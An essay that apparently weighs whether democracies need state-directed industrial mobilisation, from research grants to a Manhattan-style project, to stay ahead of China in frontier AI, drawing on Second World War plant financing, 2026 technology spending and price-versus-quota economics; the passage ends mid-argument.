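# Whether democracies need top-down industrial mobilisation to win an AI race with autocracies

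## What the claim says and what state direction involves

Top-down industrial mobilisation means that a central authority decides what an economy builds and directs money, materials and people to it. Governments have mostly done this in war. In 1942 the United States stopped the production of civilian cars so that the factories could make tanks and aircraft. It also ran the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Since 2024 several American writers and officials have argued that the United States and its allies will need something similar to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. Their opponents expect it to slow the leading country down.

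The dispute is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models. Building them takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Compute requires chips, data centres and electricity. Many participants expect the next developments to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it.

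Many on both sides also see the rivalry as a test of each side's political and economic system. If a democracy could win only by copying its rival's control over the economy, the result would be evidence about democracy as well as about AI.

### The argument and its main statements

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the case for mobilisation runs like this:

1. Frontier AI will decide the balance of military and economic power.
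2. An autocracy can concentrate a nation's resources on it.
3. Private firms left alone will build too little, too slowly or too insecurely to stay ahead.
4. Therefore a democracy must mobilise from the top.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the claim in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that AI would alarm Washington late and suddenly, much as Covid-19 did in March 2020, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and a coalition of democracies would form around the effort. He thought this need not mean literal nationalisation, and that the government's relationship with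 the laboratories might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But whoever ran the project would have to put the American economy on a "wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim, that the government will step in, is "not normative, but descriptive". This forecast could come true even if the government weren't needed to win, since officials might step in out of fear, or to control a weapon, while private firms were comfortably ahead. Evidence for the forecast is therefore not necessarily evidence that winning requires the government. Aschenbrenner makes that stronger claim in the same chapter, where he writes that the West will need the project to "win the race against the authoritarian powers".

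In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the forecast would come true. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also wrote that the administration was, in effect, already running a system of pre-release approval for advanced models. Three bills before Congress would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. So Washington has become heavily involved roughly when Aschenbrenner said it would, but its role in these measures is to oversee safety, and none of them directs money, chips or electricity towards AI.

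The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* brought the claim to Congress in official form five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Congress created the Commission in 2000 as an advisory body, and it cannot spend money or give orders. All twelve members voted for the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission used an unusually strong definition of AGI, systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence.

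The Commission listed two specific actions under this heading. Congress should give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense should give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating". This is the highest priority a defence order can carry, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before other work.

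The Commission's later proposals are more varied. In 2025 it urged a national initiative to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights AI proposals from the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), and these are narrower than a crash programme. One would require security assessments before Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are put to sensitive uses. Another would make exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

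Aschenbrenner and the Commission rest their cases on different parts of the premise about private firms. Aschenbrenner did not expect the firms to run short of money soon, and thought the big technology companies would each invest many hundreds of billions of dollars, according to passages that Axios collected in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Axios also notes that he is an AI investor. His main complaint was that a startup cannot keep Chinese intelligence from stealing its models, and that such a theft would erase any lead. The Commission's two actions concern pace and scale, and neither would protect a laboratory from spies. Evidence that private investment is ample therefore weakens the Commission's case much more than Aschenbrenner's.

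The Commission partly undercut itself on the premise that autocracies can concentrate resources. It described China's approach as centralised and top-down, with massive subsidies for chips, batteries, robotics and AI, but also called it "market-distorting" and said it was accompanied by a property collapse, weak consumer demand and rising debt. It found that among the hundred largest firms on Chinese exchanges, state-owned enterprises had reached 54 percent of market value by June 2024, while the share of non-public firms had fallen to 33 percent and their revenue had stagnated. These findings suggest that an autocracy can move resources, but they don't establish whether it moves them to the right places or whether China runs its AI industry this way at all.

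A broader version of the worry, less tied to AGI, comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In *Without Fundamental Policy Change US Risks Losing Techno-Economic-Trade War With China* (2026), its president, Robert Atkinson, described a coordinated Chinese campaign to dominate advanced industries and said incremental policy was no answer to it. He thought it was probably too late for the United States to win and that the realistic aim was to avoid losing. By November, ITIF had published a series called *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War*, whose ninth part is about finding the political will to transform America's economic system.

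"Winning" has more than one meaning in this debate. For Aschenbrenner it means reaching superintelligence first, since a lead of months could decide a war. For ITIF it means keeping whole industries over decades, which depends much more on diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across an economy. A crash programme could plausibly help a country reach superintelligence first but do little to help it keep its industries.

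Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a democratic government taking charge would do better than the firms and nothing milder would be enough. On the first condition, Aschenbrenner admits that he expects the government to be late and clumsy, and he calls the project's competence perhaps its most important unknown. He spends less effort on the second. He rejects licensing and safety standards as too slow for the crisis he foresees, but that does not rule out other milder measures, such as buying more AI, paying for power lines and lending counter-intelligence officers to the laboratories.

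The opposing camp attacks this unstated premise most directly. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues that markets are a discovery process, in which competition reveals which firms, designs and uses will succeed because nobody knows beforehand. Officials who own or direct the industry have to choose before that happens. He extends the objection from "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, to "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He would handle AI's risks with broad taxes and generally applicable rules. The argument is most convincing for research, where it is uncertain what will work. It is weaker for electricity supply, for example, because data centres' need for power is already known.

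### Other reasons for state control

Much of the public argument for government control of AI has nothing to do with beating China. Aschenbrenner gives several other reasons in addition to the race. He thinks commercial competition would push laboratories to neglect safety. He also wants a "sane chain of command", because he thinks no chief executive should control what he considers the most powerful weapon ever made, just as none may own a nuclear arsenal. Someone could accept either reason and still be certain that private firms would win the race.

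The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for nationalisation on the grounds of danger and distrust of the "oligarchs" who own the firms. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also consider danger but oppose a national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, and they compared a US government project with lightly regulated private development. The government project scored better on misuse, because a single project can limit who gets the technology. Both options scored badly on losing control of the AI, and the government project scored worse on war and the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. Barnett and Scher would rather build the means to halt frontier AI internationally. They also list what a national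 project must achieve, including turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, a step assumed in the premise about the balance of power.

A third reason is to share the gains. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, and the fund holding the stock would eventually pay every American. Sanders introduced a bill to do this in June 2026 (Common Dreams, *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*), though Fortune (2026) thought it unlikely to become law. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) also treated public stakes mainly as a question of who gets the wealth.

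Sanders's plan for the state to take shares in companies would be a large intervention, but it is not mobilisation. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he said of the stock, as quoted in Fortune. Because the companies would receive no money for their shares, the transfer itself would not fund any more chips or power stations. A country could also have state ownership without state direction, or the reverse.

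Security is the only reason for state direction that belongs to both the debate about safety and the debate about winning the race. Secrecy about dangerous models is a safety matter, but theft also erases a lead.

### Five degrees of state direction

"State direction" can mean anything from awarding a research grant to building a secret city in the desert, and people on both sides of the debate shift between these meanings. A scale of five degrees helps to distinguish them.

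1. General rules and research funding. The state sets rules for everyone and pays for research, while firms decide what to build. The American model goes back to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president, which the Special Competitive Studies Project, in *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), calls the founding document of modern American science.
2. The state as customer. The government signs contracts for things it wants, and firms may bid or stay away. The US Air Force bought the B-52 bomber from Boeing in this way.
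3. State-financed plant run by private firms. The state pays for capacity that companies would not build at their own risk. The purest form is the government-owned, contractor-operated plant, a factory the state pays for and owns while a private firm runs it. The Lake City ammunition plant in Missouri has worked like this since 1941: the Army owns it, and a succession of private companies has run it.
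4. Compulsory priorities and quotas. The state tells suppliers whose orders to fill first, or how much of a scarce material each user may have. The DX rating is an example. Its legal basis is the Defense Production Act, the US law of 1950 that lets the president give defence orders priority and finance industrial capacity.
5. A single state-run project. One public authority sets the goal, commands the budget and coordinates the work from research to production, as the US Army did in the Manhattan Project.

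The degrees can operate together. The Manhattan Project hired private contractors and had high priority ratings, so it drew on degrees 2, 3 and 4 as well as 5. A proposal's label does not determine its degree. The Commission named its programme after the Manhattan Project, the standard case of degree 5, but the two actions it specified were a contracting power (degree 2) and a priority rating (degree 4). Aschenbrenner's project has the legal form of degree 2, which he compares to Boeing, but the substance of degree 5, because it would put one merged laboratory under one chain of command. His wartime footing for chip production would probably need degree 4.

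If research grants and government purchases count as mobilisation, the claim that democracies need it is nearly trivial, because almost every major technology of the past century had some of both. The claim becomes controversial at degrees 4 and 5, where the state overrides the choices of buyers and sellers or replaces them. Degree 3 is a borderline case because officials choose which factories to pay for, but no company has to take part.

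### What "require" demands

The claim that democracies require mobilisation means that they cannot win without it. A single democracy that won a comparable race without mobilising would refute the claim, even if many others mobilised and won. The Manhattan Project cannot prove it, because a success with mobilisation does not show that every other route would have failed.

There are two easy ways to defend the claim against a counterexample, but both weaken it. A defender can broaden "mobilisation" to include the counterexample, which makes the claim trivial again, or reply that AI is unlike any earlier technology. That may be true, but then the atomic bomb is no guide to AI either, and the claim loses its main historical support.

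A weaker claim is that mobilisation would make a democracy faster, or more likely to win, than it would otherwise be. This is more plausible but harder to test, because one counterexample can't refute it. Testing it requires comparing similar efforts with more and less state direction, and taking into account the disruption caused by the change itself. Suppose (the figures are invented) that reorganising an industry stops progress for six months and that work then goes 25 percent faster. The reorganised effort would catch up only 30 months after the start, so it would be behind if the race ended in two years and well ahead if it lasted five. Two people who agree about how efficient governments are can therefore still disagree about mobilisation, because they expect AGI at different dates.

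State direction may also be necessary for some jobs but not others. The central authority envisaged in this debate would raise money, allocate scarce materials, get power stations built, choose between designs and unite the researchers. Private finance might be plentiful while a shortage of electrical transformers or power-line permits holds everything up. The state would then have to act on the grid, but it would not follow that it should run the laboratories.

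Most of the comparisons come from history, where it is easy to find examples that suit either side. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and that the nuclear analogy appears to have become the most popular. By February 2025, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People cite the Manhattan Project because it succeeded and is well known, but neither is a reason to think it typical. Opponents of state direction also choose their examples, such as Japan's government-led Fifth Generation computer programme of the 1980s, which fell well short of its goals.

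The two versions of the claim need to be tested on different samples of past projects. A test of whether mobilisation is strictly necessary can look only at successes, as long as it includes those achieved without mobilisation. A test of whether mobilisation gives an advantage in speed needs failures just as much, including little-remembered mobilised projects that produced nothing. In either case, a past project is informative about AI only to the extent that its circumstances were similar: whether private buyers already wanted the product, whether engineers knew in advance which design would work, and how easily a rival could copy the result.

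## Paying for capacity that private firms will not risk

A firm builds a factory when it expects enough years of sales to pay for it. In 1940 American aircraft and metals companies did not expect this. The government wanted them to expand enormously for a war that the country had not joined and that might end quickly, leaving the new plants with few customers. A factory that was vital to the country could therefore be a bad investment for its owner. Taking on this risk has some of the clearest historical support of all the jobs that advocates of mobilisation give to a central authority.

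In May 1940, as the German army overran France, President Roosevelt called for at least 50,000 aircraft a year. American companies had built about 30,000 in total between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939, and only three firms supplied high-performance aircraft engines.

### Curtiss-Wright turns down a factory

William Knudsen, a former General Motors executive advising the government on production, tried to start with engines. In June 1940 he asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government bank dating from the Depression, to pay for a large engine plant near Cincinnati. Curtiss-Wright, the country's largest aircraft manufacturer, would run it and make more than 12,000 engines a year.

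The RFC's terms, set out in American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* (2026), were generous. It would lend the whole cost of the plant at 3 percent, plus $22 million of interest-free working capital. Curtiss-Wright would repay the construction loan only through sales to the Army and Navy, with $800 from the price of each engine going towards the debt, and would keep the plant after the war. Clifford Durr, the RFC's general counsel, objected that the company would get a factory without pledging any of its own credit. Jesse Jones, the RFC's chairman, approved the loan anyway, but Curtiss-Wright turned it down.

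An Army study written after the war blamed the risk that orders would stop long before the plants had paid for themselves. This can't be the whole explanation if Durr was right that the company had pledged so little. The law was also an obstacle. After the First World War, public anger about war profits had led Congress to limit what contractors could earn, and the limit on aircraft contracts was now 8 percent. Including the $800 for the plant in the price of each engine would have made the company's profit look larger than it was.

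Other aircraft firms were refusing contracts too. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. In October, Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits. Regulation had therefore caused some of the apparent failure of private investment in the summer of 1940, and Congress could fix that part without building anything.

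The aircraft industry had been expanding quickly to serve foreign customers. Between September 1939 and July 1940 it spent more than $52 million on new plant and equipment, and by February 1941 Britain and France had committed about $123 million to enlarging American aircraft production. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* credits these orders with bringing forward the peak of American output by as much as a year. Foreign states were acting as customers, which is degree 2 on the scale. But Britain was running out of money by the end of 1940, and Roosevelt's programme needed far more capacity than British orders had paid for.

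### Guarantees, tax relief and public ownership

Washington tried three remedies at roughly the same time. Bankers liked one of them, the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, under which a contractor borrowed privately to build a plant and the government guaranteed to repay the cost in sixty monthly instalments. But payments began only after the contractor had finished the building and obtained a government certificate, so neither the firm nor its bank could be sure of the money during construction. The contract also required the government to have enough cash on hand to clear the entire debt, so it would pay interest on a loan it could have repaid at once. Gerald White (1949) records in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* that these contracts eventually covered only $342 million of new facilities.

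Tax relief did better. Firms could normally deduct 5 percent of a building's cost from their taxable income each year, and 10 percent of the cost of equipment. From October 1940 they could deduct 20 percent a year for plant that officials certified as necessary for defence. Companies used the scheme for about $6.5 billion of facilities, roughly a quarter of all manufacturing investment in the period. However, the projects that the War Department certified averaged less than $300,000 each. A faster deduction helps a firm that expects profits, but the firm may still have no customer if the war ends. Durr's deputy, Hans Klagsbrunn, said that tax relief shortened the period of risk without eliminating it.

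Durr and Klagsbrunn argued that the government should own any plant it paid for. In August 1940 the RFC set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), to finance factories, keep title to them and lease them to experienced manufacturers, who usually had an option to buy after the war. These were the government-owned, contractor-operated plants of degree 3.

The first lease, with the Packard Motor Car Company in September 1940, shifted the risk of buying machinery away from the firm. Packard was to make 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month, two-thirds of them for Britain. By White's account, the DPC paid $8 million for machinery and Britain paid $16 million, and Packard would pay the DPC $1,500 for each engine it delivered to the US government. At about 267 American engines a month, the DPC would need 20 months to recover its $8 million. If Washington had cancelled after a year,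 the DPC would have been $3.2 million short, with second-hand machinery to sell, and Packard would have lost nothing on the machines. Rent is an ordinary business expense, so the payments did not inflate Packard's profit the way the loan would have inflated Curtiss-Wright's.

The leases worked best because they removed a risk that the other two remedies only reduced. Manufacturers still had to run the plants well to earn anything. The DPC was also quick. It used standard terms, let the War Department and other agencies choose the projects, and often released money within a day of a request. In 1941 Curtiss-Wright came back to the RFC for DPC financing because it had found the guaranteed-repayment contract too complicated.

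### What the Defense Plant Corporation built

By the end of the war, the DPC had financed over 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion. American Affairs credits DPC investments with 96 percent of American synthetic rubber production, 90 percent of magnesium, 71 percent of aircraft and aircraft engines, and 58 percent of aluminium smelting and refining. The DPC owned between 10 and 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity.

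American Affairs also puts the DPC's share of new industrial capacity at roughly two-thirds, which is too high. White gives two-thirds as the share of about $25 billion that the whole government financed directly. The DPC's $9.2 billion was 37 percent of that $25 billion. Charles Henderson, then the RFC's chairman, says in *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1946) that the RFC and its subsidiaries accounted for about half of all federally financed projects, with the DPC responsible for nearly $9 billion of their $10 billion. The Army, the Navy and other public bodies paid for most of the rest of the government's share.

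The state also did much more in the Second World War than in the First, when it directly financed only about a tenth of new facilities. But White warns that the earlier figure is misleading. In the First World War, the War Department often included the cost of a new plant in the price it paid for supplies and the contractor kept the plant, so the public also paid for many factories it didn't own.

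One of the DPC's cheapest schemes guaranteed purchases of machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that aircraft plants needed. The small firms that made these tools were reluctant to expand, even though some had a backlog of eighteen months, because they remembered how abruptly the Army had cancelled its orders in 1918. From December 1940 the DPC placed pooled orders for standard tools before anyone knew which factory would use them. It guaranteed a price and advanced 30 percent in cash, and its obligation lapsed when a manufacturer bought the tool. Nearly half the machine tools made in the United States from 1941 to 1945 went through this pool. Henderson put total commitments at about $1.9 billion and the RFC's net investment in tools it had to take up at less than $3 million, or under 0.2 percent. The guarantee cost so little because the war ensured there were buyers, and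 in a short war the government would have had to take up many more of the tools itself.

The same is true of the plant programme. According to Henderson's quarterly figures, the RFC and its subsidiaries authorised about $2.1 billion for plant and equipment from June 1940 to the end of 1941, and $2.6 billion in the first three months of 1942 alone. Most of the expansion came after Pearl Harbor, when nobody still doubted that the orders would continue. The leases were well designed, but by then the war had removed much of the uncertainty they were meant to address.

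Some of the government's investments did turn out badly. By September 1947 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had handed over $4.6 billion of industrial property for disposal, nearly all of it formerly owned by the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), and the disposal agency had sold $1.6 billion of it. The companies' fear of surplus plant had been reasonable. Auditors also complained of "excessive disregard of cost" and found that the DPC had never worked out its exact investment in each plant. When operators returned their factories, the DPC couldn't be sure it had got them all back.

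### Jesse Jones and the aluminium shortage

Aircraft need aluminium, and in 1940 Alcoa made all of the raw aluminium in the United States. It was also the planners' only source of information about the industry. Alcoa assured them that it had enough capacity, and officials repeated this until the War Department prompted a new estimate, which showed a shortfall of at least 600 million pounds of aluminium.

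The production office wanted half of the new capacity to go to companies other than Alcoa. In June 1941 the DPC's staff agreed terms with a newcomer, Reynolds Metals. Jones then stopped them and personally negotiated with Alcoa's chairman for a week. He began by asking the chairman how aluminium was made. Under the resulting contract, Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of capacity, and Reynolds would operate only 100 million of it. If demand fell, the government's plants would have to cut production twice as deeply as Alcoa's own. Alcoa would also set the price of the ore sold to government plants. Durr thought the terms probably broke antitrust law, and the Justice Department was already prosecuting Alcoa as a monopoly.

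Sorting out the dispute took months. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, less than 10 percent of the new capacity was available, and aluminium shortages disrupted aircraft production through much of 1942. American Affairs attributes the lack of capacity to Jones's delays, but Jones was only partly to blame. The Reynolds talks took place just six months before Pearl Harbor, and smelters take time to build. Officials had also lost at least as much time earlier by believing Alcoa. Once under way, the programme expanded capacity nearly eightfold within four years, to a peak of 1.84 billion pounds.

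Jones also gave Bethlehem Steel better terms than other steelmakers had received, and Durr resigned over it in October 1941. In both cases the DPC had abandoned its standard contract to bargain individually with a powerful firm. State financing was fast when officials applied the same rules to everyone, but became slow and expensive when one man could decide each deal. An official who dealt with Alcoa countered that his job was to get the materials, and that trying to rebuild the business world at the same time might mean not getting them. Any government that has to buy from a few dominant companies faces this choice, and frontier AI has only a few leading developers.

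### Who deserves the credit

Two popular histories draw opposite lessons from this. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) credits business, especially Knudsen and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. In the Chief Executive interview *How American Business Saved Civilization*, Herman described Knudsen's method as a "bottom-up, voluntary system". Companies volunteered for what they could make best, added military orders to their civilian work, and used their existing networks of subcontractors. Herman says that American war production was already approaching Germany's by December 1941, and that the officials who replaced Knudsen kept his system.

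Mark Wilson spent ten years in military, government and company archives, and his *Destructive Creation* (2016) gives much more of the credit to the state. He told his university, UNC Charlotte, in *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* that public bodies financed and regulated much of wartime production. He also found that companies ran a publicity campaign during the war to promote their own contribution and play down the government's.

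Reviewers found Herman's *Freedom's Forge* enjoyable and partisan. Kirkus Reviews praised it as a fresh approach, while Christopher Rein attacked it in a review as an attempt to rewrite history, commissioned and funded by the conservative American Enterprise Institute. The economist Noah Smith liked it better than any other book he had read on the subject, but objected in Noahpinion's *Book Review* that it was "too one-sided", because the production would never have happened without government money. In his account, officials decided what to make, paid for it and secured the materials, while companies designed and built it.

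Two reviewers of Wilson's *Destructive Creation* disagree about whether it shows that small firms and subcontractors mattered more than people had realised. The economic historian Taylor Jaworski (2017) was convinced, though he noted that quantitative work on this remained to be done. Thomas Duncan (2017) thought Wilson's own evidence weakened the argument, since large firms dominated the main contracts and mid-sized ones found conversion very expensive. Duncan also doubted Wilson's suggestion that the war offers lessons for problems such as climate change, because a country at war has the one overriding aim of producing weapons in great quantity, while a peacetime economy has to serve many conflicting wants.

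Wilson's account of the financing is more accurate than Herman's. Congress voted funds for thousands of planes in the summer of 1940, but manufacturers wouldn't sign contracts. Herman says instead that Congress wouldn't help before Pearl Harbor and authorised no money for a massive expansion. The government paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting plants for aircraft production. Herman is largely right about production, because private companies ran most of the new plants and Durr never thought the government could have done this itself in the time available. The DPC's record supports combining public financing with private management, and gives little support to a state-run project at degree 5. It can't show that public financing was enough, because the government was also rationing scarce metals.

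### Private spending on AI in 2025 and 2026

The DPC existed because companies would not invest, whereas in 2026 the largest AI investors can hardly build fast enough. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The companies expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Their third-quarter spending equalled 84 percent of their total for 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. Their published accounts show roughly $410 billion for 2025.

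The usual comparisons are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put each at about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, which they equate to $100 billion today. For the Manhattan Project, this appears to be the share in its peak year, because the project cost about $2 billion over four years in which GDP averaged about $200 billion, an average of 0.25 percent a year. The table uses the higher figure, which makes the government projects look larger, and adds the wartime plant programme for scale. GDP figures are rounded, and the 2026 figure is an assumption.

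| Spending | Amount per year | US GDP | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo | | | 0.4% |
| All new US industrial plant for the war, 1940–45 | $5 billion | $180 billion | 2.8% |
| Four technology companies, 2025 | $410 billion | $30.6 trillion | 1.3% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | $730 billion | $32 trillion | 2.3% |

In 2026, four companies are spending nearly six times as large a share of GDP as either famous project did. That share is not far below what the entire American industrial expansion of the Second World War took, and the government had to finance two-thirds of that expansion.

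The comparison is imperfect because the companies' totals include Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites outside the United States, and most of the AI capacity serves customers instead of training new frontier models. But the totals also leave out every other company that is building data centres. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a broader estimate by the data firm FactSet of nearly $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments. At 0.4 percent of a $32 trillion economy, a new Manhattan Project would cost about $128 billion a year. The four companies would match that if 18 percent of their spending went towards frontier AI.

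This weakens the financial case for mobilisation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for multiyear government contracts with AI and data-centre companies, but these would now add to already very large private investment. They could still matter if they paid for things the companies neglect. Chessen and Martell, who favour a large public programme on the Apollo model, argue that private investment is heavily biased towards generative AI and that the government should fund other technical approaches as well as safety and security research. The same reasoning would apply to protection against spies, or to spare factories that would be useful only in a war. In the terms used in 1940, these have no commercial value. But a government can fill these specific gaps at degrees 1 to 3 without taking over the rest of the industry.

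### The fall in AI shares

All the 2026 forecasts predate the worst of the autumn's stock market losses. Technology shares were already slipping in late October. EconoTimes reported that on 22 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had its steepest one-day fall since June, and that it lost another 0.21 percent the next day.

A company that pays for data centres out of its profits can keep building when its share price falls. The fall is more dangerous for a company that depends on outside money, as the large companies had begun to. TMTPost (2026), in *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债*, a Chinese report on the October results, described cloud companies that had orders running into 2028 but negative free cash flow, meaning that they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Morgan Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, likewise found strong demand alongside "monstrous"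 spending. Smaller firms that borrow to build are more exposed, because lenders usually turn cautious about them first.

The fall matters little for the size comparison, because the four companies would have to cut their spending by more than 80 percent, from $730 billion to below $128 billion, before it dropped under the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. The fall does more to weaken the assumption that private money will keep coming. Curtiss-Wright feared that demand would disappear before the plant had paid for itself, and investors in 2026 had begun to worry about something similar. A long slump could bring back the conditions of 1940, when the government wanted capacity that companies would not risk building.

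If that happened, the machine-tool pool would be a more useful precedent than the Manhattan Project. The government could promise to buy computing time or chips at a set price, and would pay little if private buyers came back. The guarantee would be riskier than it was for machine tools, because AI chips lose much of their value as better ones appear, while a stored lathe is still good after five years. The case for such a guarantee also depends on a slump in investment, which had not yet happened as of early December 2026, although share prices had fallen.

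### Shares in Intel and in AI companies

The US government has recently taken stakes in several companies, including the rare-earths miner MP Materials, the metals company Korea Zinc and the chipmaker Intel. American Affairs, which lists these stakes, presents the DPC as a model for structuring such deals. The resemblance is limited, because the DPC owned particular factories that would not have existed without its money, while a government stake in a company may not lead it to build anything more.

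Under an agreement that Intel announced in August 2025, the US government paid $8.9 billion for just under 10 percent of the company. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded Intel, but not yet paid out, under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and a related defence programme. The deal made Intel, which was short of cash, more certain of receiving the money, and this may have helped it keep building. But the government gained only a claim on Intel's future value, and no additional factory. The sum is also small for the industry, since the four big technology companies spent as much every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

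The MP Materials deal of July 2025 comes closer to the DPC. Besides buying shares in the company, the Defense Department guaranteed it a minimum price for its rare earths for ten years and agreed to buy the output of a new magnet factory. Those two promises, more than the share purchase, addressed the risk that Chinese competitors would undercut the plant as soon as it opened. The government took on this risk, which private investors had been unwilling to bear, in return for new capacity.

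In 2026 the discussion turned to government stakes in AI developers. Whether a stake would add capacity depends on who receives the money. Under Senator Sanders's plan, nobody would be paid for the shares. If the government bought existing shares on the market, the money would go to their previous owners. Buying newly issued shares would give the company cash, but it would add data centres only if the company could not have raised the same amount privately. Such stakes are better suited to sharing wealth than to adding capacity.

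A separate argument for public ownership is that a stake could give officials votes, and so influence over what a company builds. But it carries the danger that Jones illustrated in 1941, because a government that owns part of one developer has a financial reason to favour it over the others. China's state funds also take stakes in technology companies and face the same problem of choosing whom to back. If a developer's investors are still willing to pay, a government stake would create the risk of favouritism without adding any chips.

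## Allocating scarce materials by price, priority and quota

In 1941 the US government could finance aircraft factories much faster than producers could smelt the aluminium they needed. Once the Defense Plant Corporation and the armed services had financed more plants than the country's metals could supply, someone had to decide which plants would get the metal. Prices mostly settle this in peacetime, but during the war the government decided it through compulsory priorities and quotas, which are degree 4 on the scale. It went through two unsatisfactory systems in nearly three years before it found one that worked.

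### Hayek's case for prices

Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody holds all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of it is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. In his example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, and its price rises. Users economise and turn to substitutes, whose prices rise too. Hardly any of these people know why tin is scarce, and they don't need to know in order to adjust.

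A planner would have to collect that knowledge before using it. Hayek thought statistics could not supply it, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters. He conceded that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. He also granted that planning would be far easier if plans could stay fixed for long periods. His argument is therefore strongest for an industry with many firms and constant change, and weaker for a few technical decisions that will hold for years.

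He added that prices work less well as they become more rigid. The American government capped most prices from the spring of 1942 to hold down inflation, which disabled much of the mechanism he described. Even without the caps, the government had reason not to rely on prices. The Army and Navy were both spending public money with hardly any limit, so if they had bid against each other for copper, the winning bid would have been little evidence of which needed it more.

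### Weitzman's test for orders

Hayek explained what prices do well but gave no rule for when orders would do better. The economist Martin Weitzman worked one out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He imagined an authority that wants the right amount of some good but is unsure what it costs to make. The authority can set a price and let producers choose the quantity, or order a quantity and accept whatever that costs. If it knew the costs exactly, both methods would give the same result. When it doesn't, both can go wrong. If costs turn out to be high, output falls under a fixed price but stays the same under an order, however expensive it becomes.

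The better method depends on two slopes. Marginal benefit is the value of one more unit, and its slope, B″, is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the last. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and its slope, C″, is positive. The authority's uncertainty about marginal cost is σ², the variance. The advantage of prices over orders is then

σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Prices work better than orders if the result is positive, and worse if it is negative. If σ² and C″ are both 1 and B″ is −4, the result is (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5, so orders work better. If B″ is −0.25 instead, the result is (−0.25 + 1)/2 = +0.375, so prices work better.

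The two cases differ only in how much harm variation in output causes. A fixed price leads producers to make less when production is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves 0.5 on average in both cases. But this variation also reduces the average benefit, by 2 when B″ is −4 and by 0.125 when B″ is −0.25.

When the benefit curve is steep, a shortfall is disastrous and a surplus is nearly worthless. War creates many such situations. Weitzman's examples include an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, and a defence just strong enough to neutralise an opponent's attack. He thought the problem was especially severe for specialised industrial materials. A thousand extra ball bearings would sit in a factory's store, but if the factory runs short of one type, everything it was going to combine with those bearings has to wait, and the loss is much larger than the value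 of the bearings.

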